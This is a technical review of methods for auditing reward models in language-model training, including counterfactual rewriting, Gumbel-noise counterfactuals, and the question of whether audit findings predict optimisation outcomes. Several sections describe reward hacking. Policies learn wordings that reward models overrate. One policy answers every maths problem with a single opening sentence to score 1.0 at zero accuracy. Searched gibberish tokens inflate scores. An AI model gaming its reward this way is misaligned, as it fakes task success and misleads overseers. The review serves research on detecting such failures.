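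*Text-Transport* instead reweights an existing collection of texts to resemble a target collection. The weights can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the collections apart, or by prompting GPT-3 with a description of each and comparing the probabilities it gives the text. The paper tested how well each method recovered the average reader response in a target collection. The classifier beat a simple predictive baseline on all three datasets, although its error on one was still 0.83 standard deviations. GPT-3 had by far the lowest error on that dataset, at 0.38. But when transferring results from Reddit comments to Gab, another social network, its error was 0.94, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. An auditor who reweights edited responses should therefore test the weights on a known average, such as the policy's mean reward.

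### Rewriting under constraints

Most reward-model audits produce their pairs by rewriting responses, which takes much less compute than sampling when the attribute is rare. Auditors have constrained the edits by asking for minimal changes, rewriting twice, or using editor models from different companies.

*RewardExplainer* adds a test that edits responses in both directions. A language model reads two responses to the same prompt and proposes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. An editor then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The removal test guards against an editor that raises every score by tidying the text, because the score would then tend not to fall.

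The paper applied this procedure to three reward models. For FsfairX, the share of proposals that passed both tests was 21% for those based on Jiang and colleagues' method, 36% for GPT-4o's, and 48% for those from the best explainer trained on the results of such tests. The best results for the other two reward models were 41% and 45%. Even after this training, an explainer's proposals failed at least one test more than half the time.

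Averaging over several editors reduces the effect of each editor's habits on the score. If those habits shift the score by independent amounts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average shift over three editors has a standard deviation of about 0.17. But the instruction may cause the same problem for every editor. If all three must keep a refusal and add advice on avoiding detection, all three will write a reply that contradicts itself.

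An auditor could request several rewrites from each editor and keep only those that a classifier cannot distinguish from the policy's own responses. However, the remaining pairs come mainly from responses where the attribute fits naturally. Their average effect may not apply to other responses, though those are also the ones where the policy is least likely to add the attribute.

Auditors can also make counterfactuals more realistic by starting with responses that already have the attribute and removing it. Deleting a compliment that the policy wrote usually leaves a plausible reply, whereas inserting one into a solemn answer may not. The auditor has to sample enough responses to find compliments, but doesn't have to match them with different responses that lack one. This method estimates the attribute's average effect on reward among responses that already have it, known as the average treatment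 effect on the treated (ATT).

### Reusing the policy's sampling noise

Another approach is to ask what the policy would have written if one thing had been different but its random choices had gone the same way. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) independently developed this idea using the Gumbel-max trick.

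The trick separates the policy's probabilities from the randomness of sampling. For each token $v$, the sampler draws a number $u_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1, converts it to Gumbel noise $g_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v)$, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,\big[\ln p_v + g_v\big]$$

Each token is still sampled with its usual probability, but fixing the noise fully determines which token is chosen. An auditor can therefore give the policy different instructions and rerun it with the same noise.

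Suppose a policy can open a reply with one of three tokens, and the auditor adds an instruction to compliment the user.

| Token | Original probability | Logarithm | Noise | Original total | New probability | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.3 | −1.00 |
| "The" | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.2 | −0.11 |
| "Great" | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

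The original reply opens with "The" and the counterfactual reply opens with "Great". If the instruction had raised the probability of "Great" only to 0.2, at the expense of "Sure", the reply would still have opened with "The". No noise that originally produced "The" could have produced "Sure" after the instruction, because the probability of "Sure" halved while that of "The" fell by only a third. A new token can replace the original only if its probability rose relative to the original's, a property Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

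They save the state of the random number generator when the policy first writes the response, which lets them reproduce the noise exactly. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer possible noise from a finished text. For the reply that opened with "The", the steps are:

1. Draw the winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution. Suppose it is 0.30.
2. Draw a total for each other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of its probability, allowing only values below 0.30. Suppose "Sure" gets −0.31 and "Great" gets −1.40.
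3. Subtract the logarithms from the totals. This gives noise of 1.50 for "The", 0.20 for "Sure" and 0.90 for "Great", as in the table.

The auditor repeats this at every position in the text. Other draws would also be consistent with "The", so one response can have several counterfactuals.

If the policy generated the original response, the counterfactuals are, on average, ordinary samples from the altered policy. However, a policy prompted to compliment the user may do so in ways that the unaltered policy never would. The auditor can avoid this by replacing a token in the response and letting the unaltered policy continue from there, as Chatzi and colleagues did. The continuation is then realistic given the new token, and the auditor only has to check how often the unaltered policy would generate that token.

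A counterfactual response generated with reused sampling noise can still differ from the original in more than the intended change. Chatzi and colleagues replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions, and the continuations stayed closer to the originals with reused noise than with fresh noise. But in one story, Captain Lyra finds treasure and loses everyone she loves. When the team changed her name to Maeve, the opening stayed the same, but the captain wished for her lost love and got him back. If the two stories received different rewards, an auditor could not attribute the difference to the name alone.

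Ravfogel and colleagues found similar side effects when they altered the policy itself. They edited GPT2-XL's stored knowledge to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, then generated counterfactuals for 75 sentences about the museum. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome. In one, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Some of these failures come from the knowledge edit, and reusing the noise cannot correct them.

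Attributes that change a response's length create a further difficulty because the noise is tied to token positions. If a compliment adds eight tokens to the start of a reply, the noise that helped choose the original ninth token now affects the first token after the compliment. The rest of the reply may then change for reasons unrelated to flattery.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection, that reusing the noise can favour the same token even when its meaning has changed. In its example, a player in a text game chooses option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In another scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Reusing the noise favours "2" again, although the first choice was cautious and the second would be reckless. The paper proposes classifying the meaning of the original action and favouring new actions with a similar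 meaning. This needs only samples from the language model, not its token probabilities. An auditor could adapt the method by sampling responses that keep listed features of the original, such as its recommendation, but unlisted features could change. This adaptation is close to matching sampled responses.

The choice of Gumbel noise is also an assumption. Other samplers can produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals, and no amount of sampled text can show which is correct. This matters less to an auditor who only wants pairs of similar, realistic responses than to one who wants to know what the policy would have written.

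### The Gumbel Machine

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, turned this idea into a tool for revising student writing. The tool infers the noise behind a student's text as if a language model had written it, then has the model write a version that deserves a different score on one criterion. A setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the old noise affects the new text:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,\big[\ell_v + \beta g_v\big]$$

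$\ell_v$ is the model's unnormalised score for token $v$. The team used $\beta=0.1$ for summaries and 0.05 for essays, and trained the model on student writing and on pairs of texts with different scores. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Similarity is 1 for identical texts. Score agreement measures how well an automated grader's scores match the requested ones, where 1 is the maximum and 0 is the level expected by chance.

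| Method | Similarity, summaries | Score agreement, summaries | Similarity, essays | Score agreement, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a minimal edit | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
| Prompt to find and replace key passages | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Training without recovered noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Training with recovered noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

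Most of the improvement in score agreement came from training. Adding the noise made summaries somewhat more similar to the originals, with little loss of score agreement. It more than doubled the similarity of essays but lowered their score agreement by a third. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did almost as well on summaries with prompting alone. One prompt gave a similarity of 0.359 and a score agreement of 0.604.

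Four teachers each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the Gumbel Machine and one from the minimal-edit prompt. They judged the Gumbel Machine's version closer to the student's text in 64 comparisons and the other version closer in 39, with 97 ties. They did not find the Gumbel Machine's versions significantly more useful overall.

Similarity and score agreement correspond roughly to minimality and fidelity, but the team did not measure realism. There is reason to doubt that the responses are realistic, because multiplying ordinary Gumbel noise by 0.1 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely token nearly every time. A chatbot sampled at a temperature of 1 would write more varied text. An auditor who wants realistic responses should therefore keep the noise scale $\beta$ at 1 and start with responses the policy wrote.

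### Letting the reward model guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start from the reward model's errors instead of a chosen attribute. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. To find the first kind, a policy trained on human preferences proposes its five most likely next tokens. The search adds the token that best combines a low reward with a high probability, then repeats the process:

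$$y_i = \arg\min_{v\,\in\,\text{top 5}}\,\big[r(x,y_{<i}v) - \alpha\ln\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the response so far and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. The paper has a plus sign before $\alpha$, but a positive $\alpha$ would then favour improbable tokens, contrary to the stated aim. The search looks for bad responses with high scores by using a policy trained on reversed preferences and picking tokens that raise the reward.

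A search restricted to the top five tokens at each step can still produce an improbable response. If an ordinary token has a probability of 0.5 and the search picks one with a probability of 0.02, the text becomes 25 times less likely. After 20 such choices, it is about $10^{28}$ times less likely.

In one published example, the prompt asks how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, and a generated reply warns against "a CybeaR AttaCK Because It is IleaGAl!" The reward model scored this refusal at −1.21 and a response describing possible methods of attack at 2.08. Scoring the refusal lower is a real error, but a well-trained chatbot would hardly ever write a refusal that way.

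Pathmanathan and Huang measure readability from a text's perplexity under GPT-2:

$$\text{readability} = \frac{400-\text{perplexity}}{400}$$

A perplexity of 20 gives a readability score of 0.95, and a perplexity of 80 still gives 0.80, although the second text is four times as unpredictable per token. The perplexity also comes from GPT-2 rather than the policy under study, so a high readability score is weak evidence of realism. Letting the search consider ten or more tokens uncovered more bad responses with high reward scores but made the text less readable, so the search used five.

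With five tokens, REFORM was better than random changes or Jiang and colleagues' attribute edits at finding good responses that the reward model misjudged, but no better at finding misjudged bad responses. The examples show that the reward model makes mistakes, but not which attribute causes them. Pathmanathan and Huang say that finding the reasons would require further analysis.

They then used the failures as training data, adding 4,253 pairs to a dataset of 42,537 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the retrained reward models on responses with padding, odd capitals, repeated phrases or misspellings, and report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

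Pathmanathan and Huang also consider whether a reward model that tolerates garbled text might teach a policy to write it. They argue that it would not as long as the original policy doesn't write such text, because selection and training both stay close to that policy. Their argument is plausible, but it implies that errors on garbled refusals would have little effect on training. Fixing those errors matters more when the reward model scores text from other sources, such as posts by people trying to evade a filter.

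### Making edited responses familiar

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) use edited responses to train a reward model. Their method, CROME, first uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for each prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness. Gemini 2.0 Flash then improves a poor answer or worsens a good one on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

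CROME also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play are paired with a question about computer cables. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should not prefer one for its style. For a score difference $\Delta$ between the two answers, the training penalty is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

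It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that generating perfect counterfactual texts is intractable and that their rewrites may change attributes other than the intended one. They keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, which selects for difficulty rather than realism. The tied pairs are unrealistic by design because they contain answers unrelated to the question, such as literary criticism in reply to a question about cables, which a chatbot would rarely produce.

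A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses directly scored 87.8% on RewardBench after CROME training, compared with 81.2% after standard training. On ReWordBench, which alters prompts and responses without changing their meaning, CROME raised accuracy from about 60% to 73%, although it did much worse than a rival method when irrelevant code was appended. On 761 RewardBench questions where the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 83.2%. Some of CROME's edits made answers more concise, which may have contributed to this gain.

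These results make CROME useful for training a more robust reward model, but not for auditing an existing one, because the training changes what the model computes. Suppose the existing model computes $2LB$, so that a long answer scores 2 points only if it has a list. Training on edited pairs could turn it into $2L$, which doesn't depend on lists. Removing the list from a long answer would then lower the existing model's score by 2 points but leave the new model's score unchanged.

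## Whether audit findings carry over to selection and training

The third premise of the case against perturbation audits is that auditors and their readers treat audit results as showing how a reward model behaves in use. That would be reasonable if the results predicted what happens when a developer selects responses with the reward model or trains a policy against it. Several experiments from 2026 measure both audit results and behaviour in use. They suggest that audits predict behaviour in use quite well when the audited responses resemble the ones being optimised, and unreliably otherwise.

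### The same reward model measured in two places

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens after a developer finds a bias and tries to remove it. They measure how much a reward model relies on each attribute by regression. With the attributes collected in a vector $\Phi$, the reliance is

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aud}}[\Phi\, r],$$

which gives the weights of the linear formula that best approximates the score on the audit distribution. A simple correction for attribute $i$ subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from every score. Measured reliance on that attribute then drops to exactly zero, but only on the audit distribution.

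One simulation uses a reward that first falls and then rises as an attribute increases. The measured reliance is 1.0 when the audited responses centre on an attribute value of 0 and −1.4 when they centre on −1.5, although the reward function is the same. A correction based on the reliance of 1.0 lowers the trained policy's true quality by 0.10, while one based on −1.4 raises it by 0.14.

Something similar could happen in an audit that edits responses. If a reward model favours length up to 300 words and penalises it beyond that, an auditor who pads answers will report a preference for length when the original answers are short and a preference for brevity when they are long.

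### Four policies with the same audit score

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the audit distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from a failed one. Their proof uses three attributes, called length, confidence and quality here, which are uncorrelated in the audit data. The true reward is quality alone. The reward model adds up all three attributes, and the correction removes length.

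The proof then uses four reference policies whose responses follow normal distributions with different correlations. Training on a weighted sum of the attributes, with weights $c$, shifts the average response by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between attributes in the reference policy's responses. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of attribute $j$ by $-\Sigma_{1j}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{1j}$ is that attribute's correlation with length. The table shows the four cases with $\beta=1$.

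| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | "Bias substitution" |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit data are identical in every row, so every audit score is identical too. This holds even for an auditor who knows the true quality of each audited response. In the last row the policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length had been improving quality by accident. (The paper's definition of bias substitution counts any shift in another irrelevant attribute when quality fails to improve, including a fall in confidence, so the term is broader than it sounds.)

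In the same construction, an audit can correctly report that the reward model favours length even when training against that model would shorten responses. Before the correction, the reward model gives length a weight of 1 in all four cases, but training against it lengthens the average response by 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.5 units respectively. If length had a correlation of −0.6 with both confidence and quality, training would shorten responses by 0.2 units.

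The theorem shows that audits can fail in this way, but not how often they do. It also requires the audit distribution to differ from the reference policy. An auditor who samples the reference policy itself can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and estimate the averages of the optimised policy without training it, but this can take a lot of data. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ responses carry about as much information as $n\,e^{-\sigma^2/\beta^2}$ responses sampled from the optimised policy. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 183. With $\beta=0.02$, they are equivalent to practically none.

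A matching theorem shows that the four results can be told apart by training one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then comparing the policies' true quality and their levels of every other irrelevant attribute. The theorem follows almost directly from how the paper defines the results, so it is mainly useful as a list of what to report. The comparison requires true quality, which a developer can only approximate, for example by accuracy on questions with known answers. It also covers only the attributes that someone has thought to measure.

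None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence. Five lowered true reward in at least one setting. Twelve improved the policy, but too few other attributes were tracked to rule out side effects. The other 13 had no measurement of how the policy's quality changed.

Wen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on how well audit scores predict results in practice. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. This makes accuracy a useful predictor, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results, and refinements such as testing more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

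### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see how a correction can go wrong, Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using scores from Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues audited. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and trained four policies at each setting.

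| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The heavier penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy also got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Trivia accuracy was 0.41, though it varied a good deal across the four runs (95% interval 0.29 to 0.52).

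Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and a length penalty discourages the hedges that make an answer longer. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from more wrong answers and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The team also did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence once the penalty was in place. The heavier penalty did more than cancel a preference for long answers, since it pushed length well below its level before training, and this overcorrection might explain most of the damage.

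The training results only partly match what earlier perturbation audits found. None of the 17 attributes that Wang and colleagues' search found in this reward model was expressed confidence. Fein and colleagues' audit came closer, since their reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that opened with a hedge, which fits the direction that policies trained with a length penalty took. But without the length penalty, stated confidence barely changed, from 0.81 before training to 0.80 after. If the preference for confident wording carried over to training, it did so only when the developer added the penalty. The comparison is loose, because a hedge in prose differs from a stated probability, and 600 training steps is a short run.

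A length penalty might also favour responses that endorse the user. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for chatbot and prompt. In the training run, however, there was no statistically significant increase in how often the policies abandoned an answer when a user challenged it. When Miao and colleagues tested a similar penalty on three other language models, quality still declined late in training, and the policies became more prone to overcautious refusals. An auditor could hardly have predicted from the reward model alone which of these side effects would appear.

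### Choosing the best of 64

Testing with best-of-N sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. Lamparth and colleagues used it to check two published corrections for length bias on five reward models. The first, by Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The second, by Fein and colleagues, finds the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt.

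Across all responses together, the smooth-curve correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation among the 64 responses to each prompt. It also shows how often a judge preferred the corrected model's pick to the uncorrected model's pick, after adjusting for length.

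| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after smooth curve | Win rate, smooth curve | Correlation after removing direction | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Llama RM-RB2 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
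| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The smooth curve turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. To see how, suppose history questions get answers of about 400 tokens that score around 3, and spelling questions get answers of about 100 tokens that score around 0. Length makes no difference within either topic, but across both, score rises by one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that slope makes the reward model penalise longer answers to history questions.

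The mistake was comparing responses across prompts, and it occurred even though all of these responses were realistic, unedited output from the policy that the reward models were selecting from. Perturbation audits avoid it because they compare an edited pair of responses to the same prompt, and best-of-N also compares responses within a prompt.

The correlation between reward and length, even when measured within each prompt, did not predict the win rate. Removing the direction brought RM-RB2's correlation almost to zero but gave the worst win rate in the table. The smooth curve left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest length preference in the table, yet its win rate was above 50%. On school maths problems, the smooth curve lowered RM-RB2's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by 0.6 points or less. Most of these effects are small. The comparison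 may also favour the second correction, since Fein and Lamparth helped develop it and the team ran the first without tuning it for each reward model.

### Ten perturbations and a training test

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to connect a perturbation audit directly to training. They audit 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit, which they describe as real-world scenarios. Five change the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or both translating and structuring it.

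For each pair of responses, the audit uses the Bradley–Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence in the preferred response before and after the edit. Let $\Delta M_i$ be the drop in confidence for pair $i$. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so an average drop of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives 0.3.

To test whether a drop could be chance, the auditor flips the sign of each $\Delta M_i$ at random and recalculates the test statistic, repeating this $B$ times. If $c$ of the results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

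$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

Flipping signs makes sense because, if the edit had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as an equal rise. The method does not assume that the drops are normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues show that they often are not. Another procedure limits false positives from running many tests.

The statistical analysis of the edited pairs is careful, but it doesn't show whether anyone would encounter them. Zang and colleagues support the label "real-world" by describing typical behaviour (users mistype, chatbots vary their formatting) rather than by counting how often each edit's result appears in conversations. Some of the edits seem realistic, such as typing errors in prompts, which are common. Others are doubtful, including a prompt that asks how to cook snails and ends with a meaningless Twitter username, and an answer translated from English into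 Chinese.

On the chat portion of the RM-Bench benchmark, translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models, while adding extra spaces around punctuation did so for only three. The most widespread weakness the audit found therefore involves replies in a language that a chatbot would rarely choose for an English-speaking user.

The edits are also not always faithful or minimal. In the published lengthening example, the original correctly works out that the 23rd of a month falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version concludes that it is a Wednesday. A lower reward model score for the longer answer would be correct. In the synonym example, the original calls a pork dish "roast beef", and the rewrite removes the error.

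The test also detects only drops in confidence in the preferred response. Skywork-V2-8B's confidence rose when the edits lengthened responses or added structure, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.49. The audit counts these large reactions as no risk, although the edits were supposed to be irrelevant.

For the training test, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies against each one, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first policy trained on clean prompts, and the second trained on prompts with the audit's edits, with instructions that steered it towards responses with the audit's stylistic changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts. The higher a reward model's measured risk, the worse its second policy did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

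That correlation is strong partly because the reward models were chosen from two extreme groups. If every high-risk model did worse than every low-risk one, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would average about −0.76. With only ten reward models, the 95% interval is also wide, from about −0.56 to −0.97 by the usual approximation.

The study's design limits its conclusion more than its sample does. Zang and colleagues added the audit's edits to the training, which made the policy-induced distribution resemble the audit distribution. Their result is good evidence that audit findings carry over when the two distributions match, but it is not evidence that a policy in ordinary training would start answering English questions in Chinese, or that the audit can predict which reward models train the best policies on clean prompts.

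### How optimisation can make rare text common

The best argument for testing reward models on improbable text is that training can make such text more likely. If an attribute adds $\Delta$ points to the reward of any response, its odds under the optimal policy are $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times its odds before training, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

For the 0.41 points that triple spaces gained, this factor is about 60 with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.02$, the value in Lamparth and colleagues' training run, it is about $8\times10^8$.

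| Share of responses before training | Share at the optimum, $\beta=0.1$ | Share at the optimum, $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000006% | 44% |

The same audit finding can therefore be negligible in one training run and overwhelming in another. A change in score means little until the auditor divides it by $\beta$. Ranking accuracy can't show how large the change is relative to $\beta$, as Lamparth and colleagues prove. Multiplying every score by five leaves all rankings unchanged, but if the developer keeps the same $\beta$, training produces the policy that a fifth of that $\beta$ would have produced with the old scores.

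An average score change can also understate the risk. Suppose an edit lowers half of the scores by 0.2 and raises the other half by 1.0, for an average gain of 0.4. At $\beta=0.1$, a uniform gain of 0.4 would multiply the odds by 55. The mixed gains multiply them by $(e^{-2}+e^{10})/2$, or about 11,000, if the two kinds of response were otherwise equally common and equally good. Optimisation favours the cases where an attribute raises the score most, so auditors should publish the spread of score changes and examine the largest ones.

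These results describe the optimum, and real training can stop far short of it. In Lamparth and colleagues' run, the heavier penalty subtracted 0.08 points per token. Taken literally, $\beta=0.02$ means that dropping a single token should multiply a response's odds by $e^4$, or about 55, unless dropping it also lowered the reward model's score. Yet average length fell by only 34 tokens. GRPO as usually implemented also rescales scores within each group, so the stated $\beta$ is not exactly the $\beta$ in the formula.

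An optimiser must also sample a response before it can reinforce it. That run sampled at most 9,600 responses, from 600 steps with up to 16 each. A response that the reference policy writes once in a million times had less than a 1% chance of appearing, although it would make up 99.9% of the optimal policy's output under the formula. Best-of-64 is safer, since only about 6 batches in 100,000 would contain such a response.

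A larger run of ten million responses would include about ten examples of text that appears in one reply in a million. A policy can also reach rare text gradually. Suppose three habits each appear independently in one reply in 100, so that one reply in a million has all three. If each habit raises the score by itself, training will include plenty of examples of each and can reinforce them separately. Once each appears in half of all replies, one reply in eight has all three. Triple spaces between all the words of a reply may not be reachable this way, because the policy would have to produce the odd spacing somewhere before training could make it more common.

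For an auditor, the probability of the finished text matters less than whether the policy can reach it through steps that it already takes and that the reward model rewards. A realism test that measures only the frequency of the whole edited response can miss this, so it helps to measure the frequency of its parts too.

### Edits before and after optimisation

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison between edits and optimisation. It studies three process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the whole response. Two are Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the solution's score is that of its last step. The third, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, looks for the first mistake, so the solution's score is that of its lowest-scoring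 step. Scores run from 0 to 1.

The team first had GPT-4o rephrase solutions, make them wordier or more concise, or reorder the text within steps. On average, these edits changed the scores of the two larger models by 0.04 or less. An auditor would reasonably conclude that neither model has much bias towards style.

Then they trained a small Qwen policy on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork model providing the reward, the score on the training problems rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions, the average fell to 0.472.

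Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The same kind of edit had lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores on ordinary solutions by 0.02. The policy had apparently found particular wordings that the reward model overrated, and an auditor who started from ordinary solutions would seldom come across them.

There are two reasons for caution. The larger Skywork model scored the edited versions of ordinary solutions, but training used the smaller one, which may be more sensitive to style. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions and scoring them with the smaller model would have settled this, but the paper does not report doing so. The 43% is also a rough estimate of style's share of the gain, since GPT-4o may have changed other things too. The accuracy figures show that the rest of the gain did not reflect better mathematics either.

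Even so, the experiment suggests an easy improvement to audits. An auditor can make the usual edits to responses that have already been optimised, such as the winners of best-of-64 selection, and compare the score changes with those on ordinary responses. If rephrasing hardly affects the average response but lowers the winners' scores, their wording helped them win. Some of the fall would be regression to the mean, because selection favours wordings that happen to score well even when the bias is small, but a developer using best-of-64 would still release responses with those wordings.

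Training against the Qwen reward model failed faster. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence makes no mathematical claim, so it contains no mistake for the reward model to penalise.

Here the policy learned to produce text that would have looked unrealistic in an audit. That sentence must have been very rare as a complete answer to a competition problem before training, but it is probably common as an opening, so the policy only had to learn to stop there. The benchmark's eight kinds of edit included swapping the question, changing its numbers and inserting false assumptions, but none cut a solution off after its first line. An auditor who rejected such an edit, believing that no policy would write it, would have missed the most useful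 test.

Searching for high-scoring gibberish was also a poor guide to how the reward models held up in training. Tiwari and colleagues used an algorithm to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, these tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger one's only from 0.320 to 0.377. They lowered the Qwen model's average from 0.287 to 0.245. Each average covers just eight solutions. An auditor who ranked the three models by their resistance to this search would have rated Qwen's the safest, but it was the one defeated in 100 training steps by an ordinary English sentence.
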